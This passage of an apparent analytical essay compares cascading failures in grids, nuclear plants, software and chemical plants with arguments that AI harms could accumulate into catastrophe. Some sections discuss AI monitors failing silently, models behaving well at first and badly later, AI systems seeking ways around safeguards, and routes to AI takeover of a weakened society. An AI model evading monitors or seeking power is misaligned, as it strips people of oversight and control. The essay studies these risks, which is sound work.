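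ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause and left the question of blame to national authorities. The regulator opened proceedings over signs of rule-breaking, some of which had lasted for "prolonged periods of time", according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). If that is right, the breaches added to the stress but did not trigger the blackout. By 3 December 2026 the regulator had set its first proposed fines, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Three cases carried the most serious rating, including one against Redeia, the grid operator's parent company.

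The trade publication Digital Substation put the recovery time at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but warned that nobody had fully tested the procedure. Operators restart a dead grid from power stations that can start without outside electricity. Some of the stations in the plan were unavailable that day, so operators had to use others. This recovery is therefore weak evidence that the next would be as quick.

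### Backups that fail together

Nuclear reactors need electricity for cooling even after they shut down, so plants have several backup generators. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as planned. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the plant, where the four worst-hit reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The flood left only one of the 13 generators usable. Two of the others were in a separate building and escaped the worst of the flood, but the water ruined the switchboards that connected them to the reactors.

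As with the three safety valves in one factory hall, multiplying the generators' separate failure rates would have understated the danger, because one flood could disable most of them. The calculation would also have ignored that the plant was more likely to lose its generators when it needed them, since a large offshore earthquake can both bring down power lines and raise a tsunami. Nobody could have learned this from reliability figures gathered on ordinary test days. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built defences against one.

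The shared failure then led to a cascade. Without cooling, the fuel in reactor 1 melted and produced hydrogen, which exploded on 12 March. The blast damaged cables and hoses that workers had just laid to restore power and cooling. Two days later, an explosion at reactor 3 damaged fire engines and hoses ready for use at reactor 2, which also melted down. More distance between the reactors might have prevented some of this, but it would not have prevented the flooding.

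The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 also had a shared cause, but far less of a cascade. CrowdStrike sells security software, and at 04:09 UTC it sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update called for 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many in airlines, hospitals and banks. The update crashed these computers directly, so the crashes at hospitals did not cause those at airports.

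CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This spared computers that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand. The outage also caused some further failures, including at Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the disruption.

CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. If the faulty update had gone first to 1% of the affected computers, and those crashes had alerted engineers before the next stage, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, even though all the computers would still have shared a supplier.

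### Domino accidents in chemical plants

Cascades in chemical plants usually spread through fire or explosion. A burning tank heats the tank beside it until that one bursts. At a gas depot outside Mexico City in November 1984, a leak led to a fire and then to a series of tank explosions that killed about 500 people.

R. M. Darbra, Adriana Palacios and Joaquim Casal studied 225 such accidents since 1961 in *Domino Effect in Chemical Accidents* (2010). The two most common sequences, an explosion followed by a fire and a fire followed by an explosion, each made up a little over a quarter of the cases. The study included only accidents that had reached a second stage, and roughly one in seven of these went on to a third.

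An earlier survey, *Statistical Analysis of Domino Chemical Accidents* (S. P. Kourniotis and colleagues, 2000), included accidents that did not spread, so it gives some indication of how often a first stage leads to a second. It examined 207 major accidents between 1960 and 1998 and found a domino effect in 114 of them, or 55%.

The 55% figure overstates the chance that a fire in a chemical plant will spread, because accident databases draw heavily on press coverage and official inquiries, which seldom cover a fire that workers put out in ten minutes. If there were also 2,000 unrecorded small fires that did not spread, the true share would be about 5%. The figure for third stages has the same bias to a lesser degree, since an accident that reaches a second stage is unlikely to go unrecorded.

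### How far a blackout spreads

Utilities record every outage of a major line, including the small ones, so the bias is weaker. In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation in an Electric Power System* (2008), Hui Ren and Ian Dobson used nine years of records from a grid with about 200 lines. They grouped outages close together in time into cascades and divided each cascade into generations, with each generation assumed to trigger the next. Each outage led to an average of about 0.25 further outages. With that branching ratio, the formula derived earlier gives an average cascade of 1.3 outages.

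So most line failures lead to no others. But Dobson's later work found that the ratio rises as a cascade goes on, because each loss weakens the grid. An average dominated by first failures therefore makes long cascades look rarer than they are. A storm that brings down several lines causes the opposite error, as the new hacking tool did in the earlier example.

Records of whole blackouts show how much rare, long cascades matter. Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Dobson and Bruce Poole analysed 15 years of North American blackouts in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004). They found that the frequency of blackouts fell slowly with size, roughly following a *power law*. For example, if every blackout is larger than one unit and the share larger than any given size is one divided by that size, one in ten will exceed ten units. If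 sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of one unit, only about one in 22,000 would.

Carreras and colleagues suggest that grids drift towards the conditions in which large blackouts occur. Growing demand and pressure to cut costs use up spare capacity until a blackout prompts repairs and upgrades, and then the spare capacity shrinks again. If so, preventing small blackouts could let stress on the grid build up and make large ones more likely. The pattern of blackout sizes alone does not prove this, because storms also vary enormously in size and could produce a similar pattern.

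### Two networks that need each other

A power grid depends on computers for control, and those computers depend on the grid for power. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, models this by pairing each power station with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some stations disables their partner computers, which cuts other computers off from the main network and disables their stations too. Failures continue to spread between the two networks in this way until no more occur.

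Let p be the share of stations that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per station or computer, and P the share still working at the end. If both networks have random links, then

One network alone: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Two dependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The bracket is the chance of being connected to the main body, and it is squared because both partners must be connected. With four links on average, the results are:

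| Stations removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its stations are gone. The paired networks lose their last 31% all at once when the initial damage passes about 38.6%. Seeing them survive 38% damage might therefore give little warning that they would collapse at 39%.

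This result depends on every station needing one particular computer to run. A second paper that year, by Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin, showed that the collapse becomes gradual again if enough stations can run without a computer. The original model also ignores how electricity flows. It treats a station as working whenever it has a connection, but in Ohio the danger was that connected lines were carrying too much power.

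Links between networks can also reduce the risk of cascades. *Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2012) modelled networks that pass on excess load. A few links made large cascades rarer by letting each network shed load onto the other. Too many links made them more common, because each network then took on more of the other's excess load. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali and colleagues, 2017) combined a more realistic model of a power grid with the communications used to control it. It found that closer links could lower the risk, because operators with better information could respond to overloads. FirstEnergy's control room would have benefited from such links.

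### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way that operators could not understand at the time. Perrow identified two features of such systems: *complex interactions*, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and *tight coupling*, in which one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes.

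Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan at once. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. He also warned that extra safety devices can add interactions of their own, as the relays did in 2003. He concluded that society should abandon technologies whose potential damage was great enough, including nuclear power.

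Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with examples of organisations that seemed to manage it. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short moving deck with very few serious accidents. The carriers had a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when operations became busy, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even junior crew members could halt a landing they thought unsafe. The researchers also found constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small mistakes.

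Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls, some caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm was wired wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, where it sent pilots to their nuclear-armed aircraft. Sagan judged that the evidence fitted Perrow better, though less pessimistic readers could point out that people caught the mistake in time.

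Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling before an accident, and afterwards almost any system can look complex. His description fits the 2003 blackout well after the Sammis-Star line failed, but it fits the hour before less well, because tall trees under power lines are a familiar hazard. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reported that the task force found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages. This suggests that the accident was preventable, but also that the industry had not learned from experience in the way the Berkeley researchers admired.

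### From grids to AI

Some lessons from these failures also apply to AI. If the program that monitors an AI system runs on the same computers, or shares a fault with it, the monitor can fail silently when people need it. An independent signal that the monitor is working would address the problem FirstEnergy had. Releasing a new model to a small group of users first could give the warning that CrowdStrike's customers did not get, but only if the fault appears quickly. A staged release would not catch a model that behaved well for its first month and badly afterwards.

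The records also suggest that emergency measures for fast failures have to be automatic and authorised beforehand. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for intervening in a spreading harm can weaken as evidence accumulates, because by then the intervention may come too late to work. In Ohio, the cuts needed to save the grid grew larger by the minute. But an automatic measure chosen in advance can be the wrong one, as in Spain. Shutting down every copy of a faulty AI model might stop one kind of cascade and start another if hospitals and utilities had come to rely on it.

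Kolt and colleagues cite power and internet outages that feed each other as a pattern that AI could repeat. In the model of two dependent networks, sudden collapse requires that each part rely on a partner that nobody can replace. How far the model applies to AI therefore also depends on whether organisations could carry on without it. A hospital whose staff can still work on paper is more like a power station that can run without its computer, at least until the staff lose those skills.

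The numbers carry over to AI much less well. Grid engineers know the laws that determine where power goes when a line fails, so the task force could calculate what cutting 1,500 megawatts would have done. Nobody has equivalent equations for how a company, a government or an AI agent would respond to a failure elsewhere. The estimate of 0.25 for line outages also rests on a long record of similar events, which AI lacks. And a human attacker or an AI system pursuing a goal might look for ways around a safeguard such as a relay, which power lines don't do.

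Another advantage of grids is that relays disconnect most equipment before it is damaged, which is why Spain could restore its supply within a day. At Fukushima the fuel had melted, and removing it will take decades. An AI failure would be more like Fukushima than the Spanish blackout if its first hours destroyed anything people need for the recovery.

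## Arguments that AI harms could build into a catastrophe

A disaster does the most lasting damage when it leaves people unable to recover from it or survive the next one. Researchers who study global catastrophes analyzed such a sequence involving the climate about a decade before philosophers developed similar arguments about AI.

### A collapse that stops the cooling

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the Earth by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight away. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes it as perhaps the most promising way to engineer the climate. It might cost only several billion dollars a year, and countries could have it working in about ten years. But the particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, simulations suggest that temperatures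 would rise by around 2°C per decade, ten times the 2013 rate, until they reached the level they would have been at without the injections.

Any working government would have a strong reason to keep geoengineering going, so Baum and colleagues looked for an event that would make this impossible. They settled on a collapse of society after, for example, a nuclear war or a pandemic. The survivors would then face very rapid warming when they were least able to cope with it, and in the worst case humanity would die out. Baum and colleagues present this sequence as plausible but not likely. They also point out that two catastrophes can partly cancel out, as when a nuclear winter arrives during a period of intense warming.

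Whether to start the injections then depends on whether climate change alone or the double catastrophe is more likely to cause a global catastrophe. The answer can depend on how long the injections have to continue. Suppose a collapse has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and one collapse in five becomes permanent because the cooling stops. Over 200 years, the chance of a collapse is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, and the chance of a permanent one is 3.6%. Over 400 years, the chance of a permanent collapse is 6.6%. If unchecked warming had a 5% chance of causing a permanent collapse, the injections would be worth starting if they had to continue for 200 years, but not for 400.

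Researchers disagree about how serious a sudden stop to solar geoengineering would be. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, ask whether large-scale solar geoengineering could be worse than climate change. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that countries could make a sudden stop unlikely by keeping backup equipment ready. Backups would help if one facility failed, but much less if every country able to use them had collapsed.

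The same thing could happen with any protection that people must keep running while the danger it holds back grows. For example, automated defences might block more cyberattacks every year while the companies they protect stop fixing their own security weaknesses. A long power cut that stopped the defences would then do far more harm in the tenth year than in the first.

### Stresses that meet

Most global crises don't have such a simple structure. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, describe how stresses can interact within one system until its behaviour changes, and how several systems changing at about the same time can produce a much larger crisis. They identify three processes:

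- In a *long fuse, big bang*, pressure builds slowly until a system changes suddenly.
- With *simultaneous stresses*, several pressures act on a system at once and do more damage together.
- In a *ramifying cascade*, a failure spreads outwards through the links between systems.

One of their case studies is the 2008 food and energy crisis. Expensive oil made grain more costly to grow and ship, and made it more profitable to turn maize into fuel. Several countries then restricted grain exports to protect their own people, which pushed world prices higher still. Each restriction made sense for the country that imposed it but worsened the crisis, much as relays in the 2003 blackout worsened the outage by protecting their own power lines.

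Homer-Dixon, Michael Lawrence and others later described global polycrisis, which they define as the "causal entanglement of global crises in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects". They distinguish between slow stresses, triggers and the crises that result, which makes it possible to describe how two systems are connected. Job losses from automation, for instance, might be a stress on both public finances and trust in government. A bank failure could be a financial crisis and also trigger a political one.

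A 2025 framework from researchers of global catastrophic risk divides the danger differently, into four parts. A *hazard* is an event or process that could directly cause harm, and *vulnerability* is whatever determines how much harm a given hazard does. *Amplification* is the process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the hazard was one stuck ship, but so much trade depended on the canal that the delays cost billions of dollars. *Latent risk* is a danger that people create now but that becomes active only under certain future conditions. The warming held back by aerosol injection is one example, and a hospital staff's forgotten skills could be another.

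The framework corrects a habit of treating risk as little more than a list of hazards. In this framework, a collapse may begin with one hazard but continue through processes inside society. The framework sorts causes but is not a complete causal model, and it gives no probabilities. Two people could use it to describe the same AI system and still disagree about whether the system was dangerous.

### One decisive event or many smaller harms

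In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events whose total effect is bad. The classic AI example is a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over the world's resources to make more of them and kills everyone in the process.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an accumulative hypothesis as an alternative to the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe. In the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems, none of them superintelligent, disturb separate parts of the economy, politics and the military. The disturbances spread along particular links, for instance from job losses to political unrest, and begin to reinforce each other. Society may partly recover several times, but it becomes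 less able to correct itself with each new disturbance. Eventually, an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

The two views are closer than they first appear. Any permanent loss must become permanent at some time, so even a slow decline has a decisive moment, though perhaps nobody would notice it. Ord also describes climate change as a gradual process made up of many people's choices. The views differ mainly on what causes the decisive moment, which affects how to prevent it. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls against a superintelligence, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find.

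She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment, not a forecast, set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated evidence has made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance is routine, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Civilisation still functions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and the blackouts crash financial markets and cause riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate. AI systems fail in hospitals and communication networks, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

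The story makes the sequence easy to picture, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, yet a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. Judging how much the earlier harms contributed would require imagining the same attack on a society that had not suffered them. The story is also least developed at its end, where it moves from war and dysfunction to the possibility of an irreversible collapse without explaining what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

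### Bales's three premises

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into premises that readers can accept or reject separately. *Harms* states that AI will cause several kinds of harm. *Interaction* states that together these harms will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. *Catastrophe* states that the combined damage will be, or will lead to, an existential catastrophe.

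Bales starts from a world much like today's, except that AI is more capable and more widely used. No single government or company dominates it. AI speeds up change, but people can keep up, at least with the help of AI tools. No AI agent pursues a goal without limit the way the paperclip maker does. Bales assumes all this without arguing for it, so the argument covers only futures that begin this way.

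To support the *Harms* premise, Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. The WannaCry cyberattack, which did not use AI, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Accidents could become worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, because one failure in a connected system may bring down the whole system. *Harms* is the easiest of the three premises to accept because it requires only some of these harms to occur. The case for it has become stronger since Bales finished the paper in February 2025, when he could still call language models' hacking abilities rudimentary.

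*Interaction* is harder to support. Seven kinds of harm make 21 pairs, and Bales mentions a few, such as a cyberattack that spreads knowledge of how to build weapons. His main argument is that if some harms weaken society's general ability to respond to problems, all the others become worse, which he can argue without going through the pairs. He describes four ways this could happen.

Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to describe how growing numbers of people compete for a place in the elite. Those who fail turn against the system and find support among a resentful public. This can lead to years of instability or an attempted coup, leaving the government little capacity to deal with anything else.

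AI harms could also tie up the people and money needed to deal with them. During the worst of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little capacity for anything else. Repeated disasters can also make people defeatist, so they fail to use the resources they still have.

Elites might fail to act because the harms barely reach them. Someone who can pay for a private hospital has less reason to worry when an AI failure closes a public one. Disinformation could also keep people from agreeing on what the problem is, and AI is changing society so fast that even careful people struggle to stay informed.

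Some of these effects could feed back into their causes. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more likely to believe disinformation. The earlier formula for the average size of a cascade, 1/(1 − n), also applies here, where n is the ratio of the harm added by each turn of the loop to the harm from the turn before. Nobody has measured n for any of these loops, and Bales does not estimate it.

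### Three routes to a permanent loss

For *Catastrophe*, Bales drops his starting assumptions, because the harms may have changed the world by then. One route to catastrophe is extreme concentration of power. Unequal access to AI makes a few people, companies or countries much stronger, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons help them stay in control. Disinformation and disorder make it harder for other institutions to stop them.

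A second route is a general loss of control. Companies and governments hand more decisions to AI because competitors that do so are faster or cheaper. Each system serves the narrow interests of one group, or pursues something easy to measure, such as economic output, instead of what people want. People may notice that life is getting worse but be unable to reverse it, since any group that stops using AI falls behind.

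The remaining route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves. Bales adds in a note that a weakened society would also be more exposed to other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This version of the argument is the closest to the double catastrophe.

The argument seems to work only if governments are both too weak to respond to AI harms and strong enough to impose a lasting dictatorship. Bales suggests that some states might weaken while others grow stronger, or that weak governments might first fall to coups whose leaders then build powerful states. Both are possible, but the second adds another step to an already long chain. If each of the three premises had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only 12.5%.

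Bales gives no probabilities and claims only that the possibility deserves more study. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves aside, for example, the chance that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers. This is a reasonable way to search for dangers, but it provides little evidence of how likely they are.

### Losing influence without a breakdown

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which nothing has to break down. It involves no trigger, no sudden jump in what AI can do, and no conspiracy among AI systems to take power. The economy could be growing quickly the whole time.

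Kulveit and colleagues think economies, cultures and states serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people influence them directly by voting and shopping, but more because these systems cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the US, about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output.

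If AI does most of the work, that dependence disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers and become richer. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so the skills start to disappear before AI can do the work.

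Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Past regimes, however cruel, depended on human labour and eventually fell if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that ran on AI would not have that weakness, so there is reason to expect either outcome to last.

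Oil states offer a partial comparison. Many governments that live on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Norway's example suggests that people who secure their political rights before AI replaces their labour might keep them. But Norway's government still needs human officials, police and soldiers, while a future government might be able to use AI instead.

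This argument fits poorly into the models of cascades, which describe a system that suffers a shock and then either recovers or gets worse. Here there is no shock, so a fast emergency response would have nothing to respond to. The argument depends on whether people will use their influence before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues are pessimistic, and write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A reader who expects voters to insist on a share of AI's profits while they still can will find the argument much less convincing.

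### From disruption to permanent loss

All these arguments have to get from serious harm to harm that nobody can ever undo. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the gap in probabilities. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let Q be the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once C has happened. Then

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

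The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which may involve no earlier catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that P(C) is 10%, Q is 95% and the last term is 1%. The total is then 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%. Doubling P(C) to 20% because of an argument about cascades raises the total only to 2%, while lowering Q to 80% instead raises it to 3%. Whether a cascade destroys the means of recovery may therefore matter more than how much damage it does on the way.

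Looking only at Q can also make a helpful safety measure seem harmful. Suppose a new measure prevents half of the catastrophes, mostly those from which people would have recovered anyway. P(C) falls from 10% to 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe that ends in permanent loss falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, but Q also falls, from 95% to 92%.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid did. This answers the objection on scale but not on permanence, because societies recovered from Covid even though it reached almost every country. A global collapse could be different if it left no healthy region to help the others, but that needs a separate argument.

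The objection affects Bales's routes differently because he counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Concentrated power and the general loss of control could therefore be existential catastrophes even if everyone survived, but they would have to be permanent. Bales says that concentrated power might persist for a long time if elites use it to stay in control, which falls short of permanence. Kulveit and colleagues give more reason to think it could last, because they explain why a regime might no longer need its people.

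Sienicki and Sienicki suggest checking whether people could still reverse the arrangement in practice. A hospital may have the legal right to switch off its AI system but be unable to because nobody can run the wards without it. Regular exercises without the system would show how dependent the hospital had become. They would not show whether a whole country could switch off its AI systems, particularly if its competitors kept theirs running.

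### Would people repair the damage?

People usually respond to harm, so an early disaster might leave them safer. Sienicki and Sienicki point to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which all developed standards and institutions for managing their dangers. Bales accepts that dramatic accidents could lead to careful regulation, and that a polycrisis could make people more wary of an AI takeover. He doubts this wariness would help much overall, because the same crises would have weakened people's ability to act on it.

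A small model, invented here for illustration, makes the disagreement more precise. Let S be the share of its capacity to respond that a society has lost, and let AI harms remove a further share a each year. If people repair a fixed proportion r of the damage each year, then

dS/dt = a − rS

The loss settles at a/r, the yearly harm divided by the repair rate. If harms remove 9 percentage points a year and the repair rate is 0.4 a year, the loss levels off at 22.5%, however long the harms continue. Accumulation alone is therefore not enough for a collapse.

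Repair also takes capacity, however. If the rate of repair falls in proportion to the capacity that remains, the equation becomes

dS/dt = a − rS(1 − S)

Repair is now fastest when S is one half, where it reaches r/4, or 10 points a year in this example. Harm above that rate eventually overwhelms repair.

| Capacity lost to AI harms each year | Final loss if repair never weakens | Final loss if damage weakens repair |
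|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 20% | 28% |
| 9 points | 22.5% | 34% |
| 11 points | 27.5% | Total |

With 11 points of damage a year, a society that starts undamaged takes about 40 years to lose all its capacity. For about 18 of those years, the loss rises only from 40% to 60%, because repair almost keeps pace with the damage. Someone looking at that period could easily think the society had stabilised.

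An early shock can also help in this model. If an accident frightened people into raising r from 0.4 to 0.5, repair could handle up to 12.5 points a year, and the society in the last row would settle at a loss of 33%. An early disaster therefore helps if it increases people's efforts by more than it reduces their capacity. A limited accident that leaves institutions intact is more likely to help than a long series of crises that exhausts them.

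Aviation is an imperfect guide because its regulators could learn from one crash at a time while most of the industry kept working, and aircraft designs changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling AI. Responses to actual AI incidents are better evidence than either the model or the comparison with aviation.

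### A takeover that needs no help

A very capable AI system might take control without any earlier harm. In Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive route, the system gains computing power, which makes it better at gaining more, while people become less and less able to intervene. If this took days, inequality and disinformation would have no time to matter. Bales's starting assumptions exclude such a future, so his argument adds to the case for worrying about a sudden takeover but cannot replace it.

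But the two routes to catastrophe can combine. Bales argues that a society in polycrisis would be easier for an AI system to take over, because people might already have handed the system much of the power it needed, and they would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. Since the attempt would be less risky, even a system with a fairly weak drive for power might make it. Concentrated power can also be easier to seize. Bales mentions the suggestion that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because fewer people held power in those parts.

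How much earlier harms add to the risk depends on how fast AI improves. For example, a healthy society might be able to resist any AI system that scores below 80 on some scale of ability, while a society weakened by earlier harms could resist only those below 60. The earlier harms would then change the outcome only for systems between 60 and 80, since weaker systems would fail either way and stronger ones would succeed either way. The best systems would spend two years in that range if they gained 10 points a year, but only six months if they gained 40.

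Weakness could also make a decisive catastrophe less likely, because a society with failing power grids and broken supply chains would find it harder to build the most capable AI systems. The combination of the accumulative and decisive routes is therefore most dangerous when a society can no longer govern AI but can still develop it. Bales describes roughly this situation, since inequality and disinformation would do more harm to politics than to data centres.

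### Can anyone test for a polycrisis?

Critics complain that "polycrisis" is only a new name for many things going wrong at once. *Earth's Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion*, by Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Scott Janzwood, acknowledges a backlash against the word but defends the idea as a way to encourage research on how crises interact. The complaint is fair when people use the word for any bad year. If every crisis counts as connected to every other, no evidence could show that a polycrisis isn't happening.

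Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that the accumulation of many small harms is too complex to track. She argues that the complexity is real, and that people can use a model that includes it to work out what to monitor. She accepts that researchers still have to find out which signals would indicate an approaching threshold. Until they do, a monitoring body could collect a lot of data without knowing when to issue a warning.

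Bales's *Interaction* premise is easier to test on a small scale, because it makes a claim about quantities. For two harms, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and a disease outbreak, the interaction is

H(both) − H(attack only) − H(outbreak only) + H(neither)

where H is the harm in each situation. Suppose a region normally has 100 hospital deaths a month, 110 during an attack, 150 during an outbreak and 190 during both. The interaction is 190 − 110 − 150 + 100, or 30 extra deaths that neither event would have caused alone. A result near zero would count against the premise for that pair, and a negative result would mean that the two events partly offset each other.

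Researchers would need many comparable regions to estimate this, and would have to account for common causes. For instance, attackers might choose hospitals already under strain, which would probably have had more deaths in an outbreak anyway. Researchers could use the same method to study disinformation during power cuts or job losses before an election. They could not use it to show that a loss would be permanent, because every region in the data would have had other regions able to help it recover.

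## Whether the order and pace of events change the total risk

Governments and companies have some influence over when a dangerous technology arrives. Whether a delay makes people safer depends partly on whether the danger builds up during the wait or comes all at once.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, since one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk*, also called a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, as humanity would by building the first superintelligence. Going faster doesn't usually reduce a step risk. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

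A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, while a step risk is a reason to prepare before taking the step, which may or may not require a delay. AI involves both. Launching a superintelligence would be a step, and a long period in which many companies run systems they barely control would be a state.

### Which technology should come first

Bostrom argues that if humanity is going to build superintelligence and other very dangerous technologies anyway, it would do better to get superintelligence first. A safe superintelligence could help people manage the dangers of the others, while a new way to engineer pathogens would do little to make superintelligence safe.

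Suppose new pathogens have a 5% chance of ending civilisation and superintelligence has a 10% chance. If the pathogens come first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first and would remove the danger from pathogens if it went well, the total risk is 10%. The formula for independent risks gives 14.5% for either order.

But hurrying to build superintelligence first leaves less time to make it safe. If haste raised its risk from 10% to 15%, building it first would be slightly worse than the other order. The argument also depends on a safe superintelligence being able to stop anyone from misusing pathogens, which might require surveillance that many people would reject.

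Slowing the pathogen research would change the order without speeding up AI. This is an example of *differential technological development*, Bostrom's proposal to slow the technologies that most threaten humanity and speed up the ones that protect it. A government following it might fund better vaccines and air filters now and restrict research on deadlier viruses until those defenses were ready. It would need to decide only which of two technologies should arrive first, not whether either was good or bad overall.

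The proposal is harder to apply when the same technology can both protect people and threaten them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the AI company Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Such a model protects people if software companies can repair the flaws before criminals get something similar. The risk therefore depends on which group gets the technology first, and the gap between them may be only a few months.

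The order in which AI dangers arrive may also matter. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a commentary from the American think tank FAI, argues that AI needs only to match human experts to start overwhelming existing institutions, and that people will need those institutions to manage later dangers. If so, a society could already be weakened by the time AI becomes superintelligent. Slower progress would give institutions more time to adapt but would also prolong the strain on them.

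### How long to wait

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) combines the two kinds of risk to find the best time to launch a superintelligence. In an invented example, other dangers have a 0.2% chance of ending civilisation each year. The transition to superintelligence would have a 10% chance of doing so if it happened today, and every ten years of preparation halves that chance. A successful transition ends all the other dangers.

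If λ is the yearly danger and p(t) is the transition risk after t years, the chance that everything goes well is

W(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t))

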